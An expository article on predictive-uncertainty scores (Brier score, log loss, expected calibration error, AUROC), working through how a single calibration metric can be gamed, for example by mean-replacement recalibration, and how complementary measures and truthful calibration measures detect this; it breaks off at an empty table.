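# Overfitting to a single uncertainty score, and detecting it with complementary measures

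## What a score of predictive uncertainty measures

Predictive uncertainty is the doubt attached to a prediction, usually expressed as a probability. For example, a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain, or an image classifier assigns 0.93 to "cat" and spreads the other 0.07 over the remaining labels. Statisticians call such an output a probabilistic forecast, meaning a probability distribution over all possible outcomes. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) lists flood risk, renewable energy, financial risk, epidemics and preventive medicine among the fields that now routinely issue such forecasts.

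Judging a probability is harder than judging a plain answer. If the day stays dry after a 70% forecast of rain, nobody can tell from that day alone whether 70% was a good forecast. That takes many forecasts and outcomes, which model developers usually summarise in one score. They tune the model on this score, use it to rank rival models and report it in the paper. The score is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that they optimise or report in place of the property they want. Overfitting to a single uncertainty score means improving the proxy while that property stays the same or gets worse. Developers can detect this with a complementary measure, a second measure that nobody optimised and that responds to something the first one misses or mixes with other things.

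An invented example shows how the common scores differ. In a long series of yes-or-no events, half have a true probability of 0.9 and half have a true probability of 0.1, so overall the event happens half the time. Forecaster A cannot tell the two kinds apart and always predicts 0.5. Forecaster B can tell them apart but exaggerates, predicting 0.99 for the likely events and 0.01 for the unlikely ones. Forecaster C predicts the true probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1.

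### Negative log-likelihood, the Brier score and honesty

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. When C says 0.9, its loss is −log 0.9 if the event happens, or 0.105 with natural logarithms, and −log 0.1, or 2.303, if it doesn't. The event happens nine times in ten, so C's average loss is 0.325. A's loss is 0.693 every time. B's loss is only 0.010 when the event happens but 4.605 when it doesn't, which averages 0.470. The NLL is also called log loss, cross-entropy and (in meteorology) the ignorance score. With its sign reversed and computed on held-out data, it is the test log-likelihood.

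NLL has no upper bound, and a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, thinks it reasonable to penalize forecasts that rule out possible events, but counts it as a weakness that one data point can greatly change the average, especially in datasets with a few wrong labels.

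The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. For a yes-or-no event it runs from 0 to 1, and again lower is better. (Some papers add up the squared differences over both classes, which doubles every score, so Brier scores from two papers may be on different scales.) A gets 0.25, C gets 0.09 and B gets 0.0981. The Brier score penalizes B much less heavily than NLL does. When the less likely outcome occurs, B's Brier penalty is 0.98 and C's is 0.81, whereas B's NLL penalty is exactly twice C's.

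Both are proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if, on average, no other forecast scores better than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse. The idea goes back to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, I. J. Good followed with the logarithmic score in 1952, and John McCarthy first stated the general condition clearly in 1956.

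For the Brier score the check takes one line of algebra. If the true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term on the right does not depend on p. The first is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the expected score is best only when p equals q. The average absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score. Under it, C would score 0.18 by reporting the true probabilities, but could improve that to 0.10 by rounding 0.9 up to 1 and 0.1 down to 0. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper. B and C both favour the likelier outcome every time and are both right in 90% of cases, so accuracy does not distinguish them.

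### Calibration, refinement and the measures for each

A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. *Calibration Tests Beyond Classification* (Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten, 2022) gives the classic example of a weather forecaster who predicts rain with probability 60% on many days. She is calibrated at 60% if it rains on 60% of those days, and calibrated overall if the frequency of rain also matches the other probabilities she forecasts. Formally, the probability of the event given a forecast of p must equal p.

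The usual number for this is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by their stated probability, often ten or fifteen bins of equal width. Suppose a bin holds n of the N predictions, with average stated probability p and observed frequency f. Then

ECE = sum over bins of (n / N) × |f − p|.

For classifiers with many classes, researchers usually apply the formula only to the top label, so p becomes the average confidence in the chosen answer and f the share of chosen answers that were right. This requires less than getting the whole list of class probabilities right. In the example, the two versions agree. B assigns a probability of 0.99 where the frequency is 0.9 and 0.01 where it is 0.1, a gap of 0.09 in both bins, so B's ECE is 0.09, while C's is 0.

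A's ECE is also 0, because A says 0.5 every time and the event happens half the time. These forecasts are calibrated, but they don't help a listener tell one case from another. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, recommends ECE as the default when comparing or tuning models for calibration, but also warns of "degenerate" cases in which a model is perfectly calibrated because it always outputs the same confidence, equal to its own accuracy. Both remarks are fair, and together they show the risk of relying on ECE alone.

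A lacks refinement, which is how well the predictions separate cases with different outcome frequencies, regardless of whether the stated numbers are right. A common measure of that separation is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly drawn case in which the event happened had a higher forecast than a randomly drawn case in which it did not, with ties counting as half. A's forecasts always tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, which means no separation. For B and C, a case where the event happened had the high forecast with probability 0.9, and a case where it did not had the low forecast with probability 0.9. The two cases are therefore ordered correctly with probability 0.81 and tied with probability 0.18, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

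| Forecaster | Says | ECE | Brier score | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 always | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.470 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.325 | 0.90 |

ECE ranks A equal to C and ahead of B. AUROC ranks B equal to C because it depends only on the order of the forecasts, so B's AUROC would be the same if the forecasts were 0.51 and 0.49. The two proper scores rank C first, as they must, and B far ahead of A, even though B is the only miscalibrated forecaster.

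AUROC has a second use that is easy to confuse with the one in the table. For a classifier, the two groups are often right and wrong answers, and the score is the model's confidence in the answer it chose. B is 99% confident in every answer, whether "yes" or "no", so its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.5. C is always 90% confident, so its AUROC is also 0.5. C has nothing to fix, because all its answers are equally likely to be right. On real data, some questions are harder than others, so a model with constant confidence has lost useful information about which answers are more likely to be wrong.

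ECE is also hard to estimate accurately. Even C, who is perfectly calibrated, would show an ECE of about 0.03 on a sample of 100 cases, because 50 events with probability 0.9 rarely produce exactly 45 successes, and the formula counts every deviation as a positive gap. On 10,000 cases, C's ECE would be about 0.003. Lane lists this dependence on sample size among seven weaknesses of ECE. Another is that a tiny change in one confidence value can move a prediction into a different bin and make ECE jump. So when two models are tested on different amounts of data, a difference of a percentage point or two in ECE may not reflect a difference in calibration.

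### What a single total conceals

The table suggests that a proper score responds to both calibration and refinement. Every strictly proper score is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term.

The result follows from the identity for the Brier score given earlier. Let c be the frequency of the event among the cases in which the forecaster said p. The average Brier score within that group is (p − c)² + c(1 − c). Averaging over the groups gives a calibration term, which is the mean squared gap between p and c, and a refinement term, which is the uncertainty that remains once the forecast is known. Refinement in this sense is an error, so smaller is better. For B, the gap is 0.09 in both groups, so the calibration term is 0.0081. The refinement term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the two terms add up to 0.0981. A has a calibration term of zero and a refinement term of 0.25.

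Frederick Sanders published this two-term split in 1963, and Allan Murphy divided the second term again in 1973. Murphy's version, still standard in weather forecasting, reads

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the calibration term. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall frequency, and resolution measures how far the frequencies in the forecaster's groups spread around that overall frequency. For B, the sum is 0.0081 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.0981. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives these terms with hardly any mathematics. Besides the actual forecast, it scores a recalibrated version, which replaces each stated value with the frequency observed for that value, and a reference forecast, which always states the overall frequency. Reliability is the actual score minus the recalibrated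 score, and resolution is the reference score minus the recalibrated score. In the example, C is the recalibrated version of B and A is the reference, so B's reliability is 0.0981 − 0.09 = 0.0081 and its resolution is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

Bröcker (2008) proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that the same split holds for any strictly proper score and any finite number of outcomes. For NLL, the calibration term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and the refinement term is the entropy of the outcome given the forecast. B's NLL of 0.470 splits into 0.144 for calibration and 0.325 for refinement. The same miscalibration therefore makes up about 31% of B's NLL but only 8% of its Brier score.

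Because the score combines both terms in one number, quite different faults can produce the same score. Suppose a fourth forecaster mistakes the kind of case once in eighty times, knows this, and states probabilities of 0.89 and 0.11, which exactly match how often the event then happens. This forecaster is calibrated, with an ECE of 0, and has a Brier score of 0.098, the same as B's. Recalibration, which adjusts stated probabilities using held-out data, would correct B's fault and lower B's score to 0.09. It would not help the fourth forecaster, who would need better information about the cases. Someone who saw only the two Brier scores could not tell which remedy to try.

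Suppose the fourth forecaster gets worse, so that it mixes up one case in sixteen and forecasts 0.85 and 0.15. B now has a clearly better Brier score, 0.098 against 0.1275, but a worse NLL, 0.470 against 0.423. More data would not settle the disagreement, because these are already the long-run averages. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that, in general, proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and they see no way round this other than choosing the score to suit the application. Bröcker's decomposition explains the disagreement: whether one forecaster's poor reliability outweighs the other's poor resolution depends on how the scoring rule weighs the two.

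The two terms are harder to estimate than the total score. Human forecasters favor round numbers, so their forecasts often fall into groups of identical values, but a neural network rarely outputs the same value twice. As Lane notes, if every forecast forms its own group, the reliability term equals the entire score and the decomposition is uninformative. Analysts then have to either bin the forecasts, in which case Murphy's terms need not add up exactly to the total, or fit a smooth recalibration and compute the terms from score differences, as Siegert does. The results depend somewhat on the method.

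### Statistical overfitting and proxy mismatch

A good score can mislead for two separate reasons, and the word "overfitting" in everyday use covers both.

In statistical overfitting, the familiar kind, a score looks good on the data used for tuning and is worse on fresh data. Suppose someone compares B and C by their Brier scores on only 20 cases. B beats C if at most one of the 20 goes against the odds, which happens in about 39% of such samples. Anyone who drew one of those samples would conclude that exaggeration improves the score. With 2,000 cases, B would beat C only if fewer than 110 went against the odds, and since 200 are expected to, that almost never happens. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) describes the usual protection: one set of data to train the model, a second to choose its settings, and a third, separate set to estimate how well the result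 performs. Choosing the best scorer among many candidates on one sample makes overfitting worse, but fresh data still reveals it.

In proxy mismatch, by contrast, the score stays good on fresh data while the property it stands for does not improve. A's ECE is the clearest example. If A were tested on a million new events, its ECE would be, if anything, closer to zero than before, but A still could not tell likely events from unlikely ones. Computing ECE on more data of the same kind will never reveal this problem, whereas AUROC and both proper scores reveal it immediately.

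A low ECE on carefully separated test data rules out a lucky sample, but the model could still be like A.

### Why a proper score is no guarantee

Using a proper score is not enough, although it does penalise A. Propriety guarantees only that the true probabilities get the best expected score. When two forecasts both miss the truth, the one with the better score is not necessarily better calibrated, and A and B are a counterexample. Models trained on real data do miss the truth, because they come from a restricted family of functions and training finds a decent member of that family, not necessarily the best.

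According to the user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it directly optimises log loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example where its predictions are not well calibrated. The example has two classes of equal size and a single input x, which is spread evenly between −3 and 1 in class 0 and between −1 and 3 in class 1. The true probability of class 1 therefore rises in two steps, from 0 to 0.5 at x = −1 and from 0.5 to 1 at x = 1.

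Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so it cannot reproduce the steps in the true probabilities. The curve with the lowest NLL has a slope of about 1.45. It gives a probability of 0.81 both just below and just above x = 1, where the true probabilities are 0.5 and 1. The flat line at 0.5 belongs to the same family and is calibrated, but it has a higher NLL because the S-shaped curve gains more from refinement than it loses in calibration. There is no statistical overfitting, since the model is fitted to the entire population rather than a sample. If the goal is calibration, the result is proxy mismatch alone, even though NLL is a strictly proper score.

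However, many large networks trained only on log loss are fairly well calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues explain this with a condition weaker than predicting the true probabilities. A predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs, such as replacing every 0.99 with 0.9, would lower a strictly proper loss. A meets this condition and B does not, which shows how weak the condition is. For smooth relabellings, they prove that the possible reduction in loss and the calibration error bound each other, so if one is small, the other is too. A deep network can represent such a relabelling with a few extra layers, and they argue heuristically that training would normally have found such an easy improvement already. The logistic regression case fits this argument, because that model cannot represent the relabelling it would need.

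However, the condition has to hold for the loss on new data, and training lowers the loss on the training data. The two losses are nearly the same when a network passes once over an enormous dataset, but they diverge when it passes many times over a small one, and calibration gets worse.

Monitoring held-out loss does not fully solve this either. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They split the validation loss into its calibration and refinement terms during training and found that the two terms reached their lowest points at different times. Stopping where the total was lowest, as most people do, gave a model with neither its best calibration nor its best refinement. They recommend tracking the loss that remains after temperature scaling,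 a recalibration that divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, because this estimates the refinement term. On the ResNet-18 run, this picks a later stopping point, after the ordinary validation loss has started to rise.

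## ImageNet classifiers with low calibration error and uninformative confidence

A developer who tunes a classifier for ECE alone can get an excellent score by discarding information. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) deliberately did this to a pretrained vision transformer, a strong image classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of small patches. They used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 10,000 for recalibration and 40,000 for testing.

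On the 10,000 images, they measured how often the model's top answer was right, about 85% of the time. On the 40,000, they kept every answer but replaced its confidence with that accuracy, so an answer with 99% confidence and one with 40% both ended up at about 85%. They call this mean-replacement recalibration and compared it with three standard methods: temperature scaling, histogram binning (which replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin) and isotonic regression (which fits a rising step function). All scores below are multiplied by 100.

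| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14 | 9.42 | 65.35 | 22.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 56.83 | 21.95 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03 | 5.06 | infinite | 27.17 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82 | 4.53 | infinite | 24.13 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14 | 0.18 | 144.66 | 27.51 |

Mean replacement is the best method in the table when judged by accuracy and ECE, and many papers on calibration report little else. Chidambaram and Ge point, as an example, to a 2019 study by Thulasidasan and colleagues, which popularised one training method for calibration and reported only accuracy, ECE and a related measure of overconfidence. They don't dispute the study's findings, but a reader couldn't have used those three measures to tell a real improvement from mean replacement.

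When every prediction has the same confidence, only one bin is occupied, so the ECE of 0.18 is the difference between the accuracy on the 10,000 images and the accuracy on the 40,000. Accuracies on two random samples of those sizes typically differ by about 0.3 percentage points. The score therefore depends on how alike the two samples are, and not at all on whether the model can distinguish hard images from easy ones. Chidambaram and Ge got the same result with three other networks on ImageNet and with a smaller network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. ECE after mean replacement was between 0.07 and 0.34, and always lower than after temperature scaling.

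### Why NLL more than doubles

NLL needs a probability for every class, but mean replacement supplies only one, so Chidambaram and Ge divided the remaining probability equally among the other 999 classes. This choice is unrelated to confidence in the top answer, but it is part of the reason NLL detects the trick easily in the table.

That makes the 144.66 simple to reproduce. If the top answer is right, which happens with frequency 0.8514, the loss is −log 0.8514 = 0.161. If it is wrong, the true class has a probability of only 0.1486/999, or about 0.00015, and the loss is 8.813. The average is

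0.8514 × 0.161 + 0.1486 × 8.813 = 0.137 + 1.310 = 1.447,

or 144.66 before rounding and after multiplying by 100.

The loss of 8.813 is the sum of −log 0.1486 = 1.906, for putting only 15% on the top answer being wrong, and log 999 = 6.907, for spreading that 15% evenly over the other 999 classes. The second term contributes 0.1486 × 6.907 = 1.026 to the average loss, which is 71% of the total. The remaining 0.420 is the average log loss of a forecaster who predicts only whether the top answer is right and always says 85%.

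The size of the increase in NLL depends on the number of classes. On CIFAR-10, where there are nine other classes instead of 999, mean replacement raised NLL by only about a third, from 29.21 to 38.52, even though the confidence was exactly as uninformative as on ImageNet.

A slightly less crude version might not raise NLL at all. Suppose the developer sets every top confidence to 0.85 but keeps the model's original proportions among the other classes. The NLL is then 0.420 plus 0.1486 times the average of −log s, where s is the true class's share of the remaining probability when the top answer is wrong. This is below the untouched model's 0.6535 if s is typically above 21%. That condition isn't demanding, since a good classifier that mistakes one breed of dog for another often ranks the right breed second. To beat the temperature-scaled model, s would typically have to be above 37%. Chidambaram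 and Ge anticipate such variants, which do "something slightly more clever with the other predicted probabilities", but did not test one.

AUROC is a more direct check. When every prediction has the same confidence, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones is exactly 0.5, regardless of the number of classes or how the developer distributes the remaining probability. Chidambaram and Ge mention AUROC as a possible detector but don't compute it. They prefer proper scores on the full list of class probabilities because measures restricted to the top answer can be badly misleading. For example, a classifier with 1,000 classes that was always wrong, but always with 0.2% confidence, would have a Brier score of 0.000004 on its top answer alone, which looks nearly perfect. Its Brier score on all 1,000 probabilities would be close to 1, about the same as for a model that gives every class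 equal probability.

This is a good reason to keep the full score, but not an argument against adding AUROC. The full score covers the probabilities of all the classes, while AUROC measures only how well the confidence helps people decide which answers to trust.

### Training methods that lower ECE and blur right and wrong answers

Some popular training methods have an effect similar to that of mean replacement, but milder. The evidence comes from work on failure prediction, which uses a classifier's confidence to identify its wrong answers. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained several networks with and without methods known to improve calibration, and measured both ECE and AUROC.

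One of the methods was mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and of their labels. On CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network, mixup lowered ECE from 4.14% to 2.97%, but it also lowered AUROC from 90.76% to 86.93%. This means that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen right one in 13% of pairs, up from 9%. These figures are averages over three training runs that varied by less than a percentage point, so the drop in AUROC is too large to be chance. On CIFAR-100, AUROC fell by about one point or less, which could be chance.

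Focal loss, which gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently, lowered ECE much further, to 1.60%, while AUROC stayed at 90.70%. ECE can therefore fall without confidence getting worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. But someone who looked only at ECE would count both methods as improvements and miss that one of them had made wrong answers harder to spot.

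The mixup network may simply be making different mistakes, which are harder to detect because the easy ones are gone. This makes it hard to compare AUROC between models of different accuracy. A second measure that helps is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over every possible confidence threshold, which falls when a model makes fewer mistakes or detects them better. A larger follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), found that mixup raised accuracy from 94.30% to 94.69%, yet this average error rate still rose from 0.95% to 1.63%.

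The damage is greatest where the model is most confident. At a threshold loose enough to accept 95% of the right answers, the mixup network in the 2023 experiments accepted 41% of the wrong ones, compared with 45% for the ordinary network. Its disadvantage must come from stricter thresholds, which people choose when mistakes would do more harm.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how these methods reduce overconfidence. The methods lower confidence on all images until the average matches the accuracy. Confidence in correct answers falls too, and it overlaps more with confidence in incorrect ones. For mixup and label smoothing, calibration error fell over all images but rose on the correctly classified ones.

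Temperature scaling does much less harm. It never changes the chosen answer, and with only two classes it wouldn't change the order of the confidences either. With ten or more classes, the order can shift a little. In the follow-up by Zhu and colleagues, AUROC on CIFAR-10 went from 90.76% to 89.15% when they chose the temperature on validation data, and to 90.88% when they chose it on the test data itself. So temperature scaling improves calibration but doesn't help detect mistakes. For that, Zhu and colleagues recommend training methods that find flat minima, where the network's weights can change slightly without raising the loss much. They report better failure prediction and good calibration from the same network.

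### Label smoothing

Label smoothing did the most harm in the 2023 experiments, lowering AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 90.76% to 81.89%. It is so common in ImageNet training that papers sometimes don't mention it. Ordinary training gives the true class a target probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing takes a fraction α of that probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the true class and 0.0001 for each of the others. This discourages extreme confidence, and earlier studies found that it often improves accuracy and calibration.

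Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, studied classifiers that may decline to answer when their confidence is low. They trained networks on ImageNet from scratch, varying only the label smoothing strength α. When they required an error rate of at most 1% among accepted answers, every network trained with label smoothing had to reject nearly all the images. They did not measure ECE, so the evidence that label smoothing helps calibration comes from other work.

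They also mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 drawings of the same classes, which the networks had not trained on. For each network, they then accepted the tenth of the images with the most confident predictions, 9,088 in all. A 50-layer network made 168 mistakes on its accepted images with ordinary training, 470 with α = 0.1, and 905 with α = 0.3. Most of the extra mistakes were on drawings. A small vision transformer showed the same trend less strongly, with 125, 260 and 548 mistakes.

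At first sight this is odd. If the true probability of the top class is q, a network that fits the smoothed targets perfectly will report (1 − α)q + α/K. That lowers high confidences but keeps them in the same order, so it should do no harm to the ranking. The trouble is that networks don't fit all images equally well. Xia and colleagues worked out how label smoothing changes the training signal for the top answer's logit, the raw output before the network converts its outputs to probabilities. Compared with ordinary training, there is an extra downward push of

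α(q − 1/K).

If the network is equally confident on two images, but its answer has a 95% chance of being right on one and a 50% chance on the other, the downward pushes are 0.095 and 0.050 respectively, with α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes. The answer more likely to be right is pushed down almost twice as hard. Over many training steps, likely mistakes therefore move up in the ranking relative to likely correct answers. Because the push is proportional to α, stronger smoothing does more damage, as in the experiments.

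Results on the test images fit this account. Among predictions with the same confidence, wrong answers had larger top logits than right answers in networks trained with label smoothing, but not in those trained normally. The logits of the smoothed networks therefore still contained the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. Xia and colleagues recovered much of it with logit normalisation, which divides the logits by a measure of their overall size and ranks the images by the largest result. This greatly improved the ranking for the smoothed networks and made little difference for the ordinary ones. Because the method produces only a ranking, anyone who needs probabilities has to recalibrate afterwards.

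### Different true probabilities behind one confidence

Mean replacement gives easy and hard images the same confidence. An unaltered classifier also does this, to a lesser extent. Suppose it is 80% confident on two equally common kinds of image, but is right on 95% of the first kind and 65% of the second. It is right 80% of the time overall, so its calibration error at this confidence is zero. But anyone who relies on the 80% will trust the classifier too little on the first kind and too much on the second.

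The loss from treating such cases alike is the grouping loss. Earlier, the refinement term of a proper score was the uncertainty left over once the forecast is known. It splits further:

refinement term = grouping loss + irreducible loss.

In the example, the refinement term of the Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If a forecaster could tell the two kinds of picture apart, the term would average (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.35)/2 = 0.1375, which is irreducible if nothing else in the pictures helps to predict the mistakes. The difference, 0.0225, is the grouping loss. It equals 0.15² because each true probability is 0.15 away from 0.8.

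No method that uses only the confidence can remove this loss. Temperature scaling or isotonic regression would map both kinds of picture from 0.8 to the same new number, so a better forecast has to use more information from the pictures themselves.

According to Chidambaram and Ge, Perez-Lebel and colleagues argued in 2023 that papers should report grouping loss alongside calibration error, and developed a way to estimate it. Grouping loss is hard to estimate because nobody observes the true probability for a single picture, only whether the answer was right. Chidambaram and Ge therefore prefer to report the whole refinement term. Its irreducible part is the same for every model on a given dataset, so it doesn't affect how the models rank. However, users can't learn from the refinement term which kinds of input to be careful with.

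In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) estimate the average of outcome minus confidence among inputs similar to a given input. This average is positive where the model is underconfident and negative where it is overconfident. It is easy to compute if the relevant groups of inputs are already known, but they assume the groups are unknown. They train a small network to place inputs in a space where the local averages are as far from zero as possible. Overconfident and underconfident cases cancel when mixed together, so the training separates them. The method also penalises neighbourhoods with too few cases, because otherwise the network would isolate every training case and fit pure noise.

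The first test of the method used artificial data with three clusters. The model was overconfident on one, underconfident on another and well calibrated on the third. The usual plot of confidence against accuracy looked nearly perfect because the overconfidence and underconfidence cancelled out. The method recovered the pattern from the inputs, confidences and outcomes, and its estimated calibration errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones on test data.

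They then applied it to twelve language models on four benchmarks, giving 48 combinations. For each combination, they identified the regions where the model seemed overconfident or underconfident and compared a smoothed version of ECE in the worse region with its value on the whole test set. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error was at least 0.06 higher in the worse region than overall. In those 18, the worse region held 41% of the test cases on average. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling reduced the overall calibration error but were unreliable inside the regions, as expected of methods that use only the confidence. A correction based on the estimated local errors reduced the calibration error in both kinds of region.

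The study does not cover image classifiers, so it is unknown how common such regions are on ImageNet. Picking the worse of two regions and computing calibration error on fewer cases both inflate the reported gap somewhat. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar reran their method on shuffled labels and with different random seeds, and report that the regions are stable.

### How bins and test-set size distort ECE

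Small samples make measured calibration error too high, as in the earlier example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster with a positive ECE. Wide bins can make it too low. Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 contains equal numbers of predictions at 0.81, which are right 86% of the time, and at 0.89, which are right 84% of the time. Each group is off by 0.05, but the bin's average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

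In *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) prove that binned ECE is equivalent to fitting a curve to the test data and then measuring how far the predictions lie from it. The curve has a separate straight piece for each bin, and the fit minimises squared error. More bins make the curve more flexible, so it follows noise if there are too many and misses real errors if there are too few. ECE can therefore suffer from statistical overfitting on the same test data that people use to check for overfitting. Kängsepp and colleagues suggest choosing the number of bins by cross-validation, fitting the curve on part of the test data and checking it on the rest. They also found that curves borrowed from recalibration methods, such as isotonic regression, usually came closer to the true relationship than bins did.

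The upward bias from small samples makes it especially hard to measure how much a recalibration method has helped. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, show that this bias shrinks as the test set grows and that it changes fastest for well-calibrated models. The estimated calibration error is therefore more inflated after recalibration than before.

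Suppose a model's predictions are spread evenly over 15 bins and are all 0.05 too high, and recalibration fixes this completely. With 1,000 test cases, ECE would fall from about 0.06 to about 0.04, an apparent improvement of 0.02 when the real one is 0.05. With 40,000 cases, ECE would fall from 0.05 to 0.006, which is much closer to the real improvement.

Gruber and Buettner recommend using the change in a proper score instead. A reversible recalibration method, meaning one that never turns two different forecasts into the same one, cannot alter the refinement term, so any change in the score must come from the calibration term. Temperature scaling is reversible, so the vision transformer's fall in Brier score from 22.73 to 21.95 estimates, without binning, how much its calibration improved. This estimate also covers all 1,000 probabilities, whereas ECE covers only the top answer. Gruber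 and Buettner prove that ECE can be zero for a model that is far from calibrated on the rest. This could matter a great deal in medicine, where a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer may call for action even when it is not the most likely diagnosis.

Mean replacement isn't reversible. It merges forecasts that used to differ, and the rise in its Brier score comes from the refinement this destroys.

### Lowering the measured error by misreporting

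The small-sample error also depends on the forecasts. Suppose the true probabilities of 1,000 events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 15 bins, a forecaster who reports these probabilities exactly can expect an ECE of about 0.038. One who always reports 0.5 can expect about 0.013, because all her cases fall in one bin and the noise averages out better. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the uninformative forecaster gets the better score.

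Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, call a calibration measure truthful if, like a proper score, it gives the best expected result to a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. They prove that ECE and the other calibration measures in use, including smoothed ones, are not truthful. The proof for binned ECE is short. Let r be a forecast and y the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Binned ECE sums r − y within each bin, adds the absolute values of these sums and divides by the number of cases. If the forecaster replaces every forecast with the average forecast, all cases move to one bin, and positive and negative sums can cancel before the absolute value is taken. Whatever the outcomes, this can lower binned ECE but never raise it.

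Even a miscalibrated forecaster can get a lower ECE than an honest one. In one of their examples, the true probabilities lie between 1/3 and 2/3, and ECE groups only identical forecasts. An honest forecaster never repeats a number, so each case forms its own group and her ECE is at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says slightly more than 0.5 gets an ECE close to zero on a large sample, even though only the honest forecaster is right on average.

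Their replacement is the averaged two-bin calibration error. It works as follows:

1. Pick a threshold at random between 0 and 1, and split the forecasts into those below it and the rest.
2. In each of the two bins, add up r − y and square the sum.
3. Add the two squares and divide by the square of the number of cases, T.
4. Average the result over all thresholds.

This measure is truthful because it doesn't divide by the size of each bin. If the outcomes are independent and the forecaster reports the true probabilities p, the expected square in a bin is the variance of the number of events in it, which is the sum of p(1 − p) over its cases. The total over all bins is then the same however the cases fall into them. The forecaster can't gain by moving forecasts between bins, and any bias within a bin adds to the score. Small changes also make the more familiar ECE truthful: squaring the gaps,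 filling the bins equally and breaking ties at random.

The proof assumes that outcomes are independent and that the forecaster predicts them all at once. Hartline and colleagues leave open whether a perfectly truthful and otherwise sound measure exists when the forecaster predicts one outcome at a time and learns each before predicting the next.

A truthful measure removes the reward for hiding information, but it hardly penalises a forecaster who has none. In the earlier example, C reports the true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, A always says 0.5, and B exaggerates to 0.99 and 0.01. On T randomly drawn cases, the expected score is 0.09/T for C and 0.25/T for A. With 40,000 cases, these are about 0.000002 and 0.000006, while B scores about 0.004 however large the sample. B's much higher score correctly reflects miscalibration, but A and C score practically the same.

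## Image classifiers trained to minimise log-likelihood loss

Neural networks that classify images usually learn by minimising NLL on their training images. NLL is strictly proper, so unlike ECE it doesn't reward a classifier for giving every image the same confidence. But a large network can keep lowering its training NLL long after it classifies nearly all the training images correctly, and its confidence on new images then rises faster than its accuracy.

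### How training NLL keeps falling

The network computes a logit z for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / sum over all classes j of exp(z_j).

If the true class is y, the loss on that image is −log of the probability of y, which works out to

log(1 + sum over the other classes k of exp(−(z_y − z_k))).

On a correctly classified image, z_y is the largest logit, so every difference z_y − z_k is positive. Doubling all the logits doubles these differences and lowers the loss without changing the predicted class. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so training can always reduce it further by making the logits larger.

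On a wrongly classified image, the true class's logit is lower than at least one other, so repeatedly doubling the logits eventually raises the loss. Once the logits are large, the loss is roughly the gap between the top logit and the true class's logit, so it grows in proportion to their scale. Misclassified training images would therefore limit how large the logits grow, but a network that classifies every training image correctly has no such limit.

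Suppose a two-class classifier has the same gap between its logits on every image. It correctly classifies all the training images and 90% of the test images. The table shows the effect of training that doubles and then triples the gap.

| Gap between logits | Confidence | Training NLL | Test NLL | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
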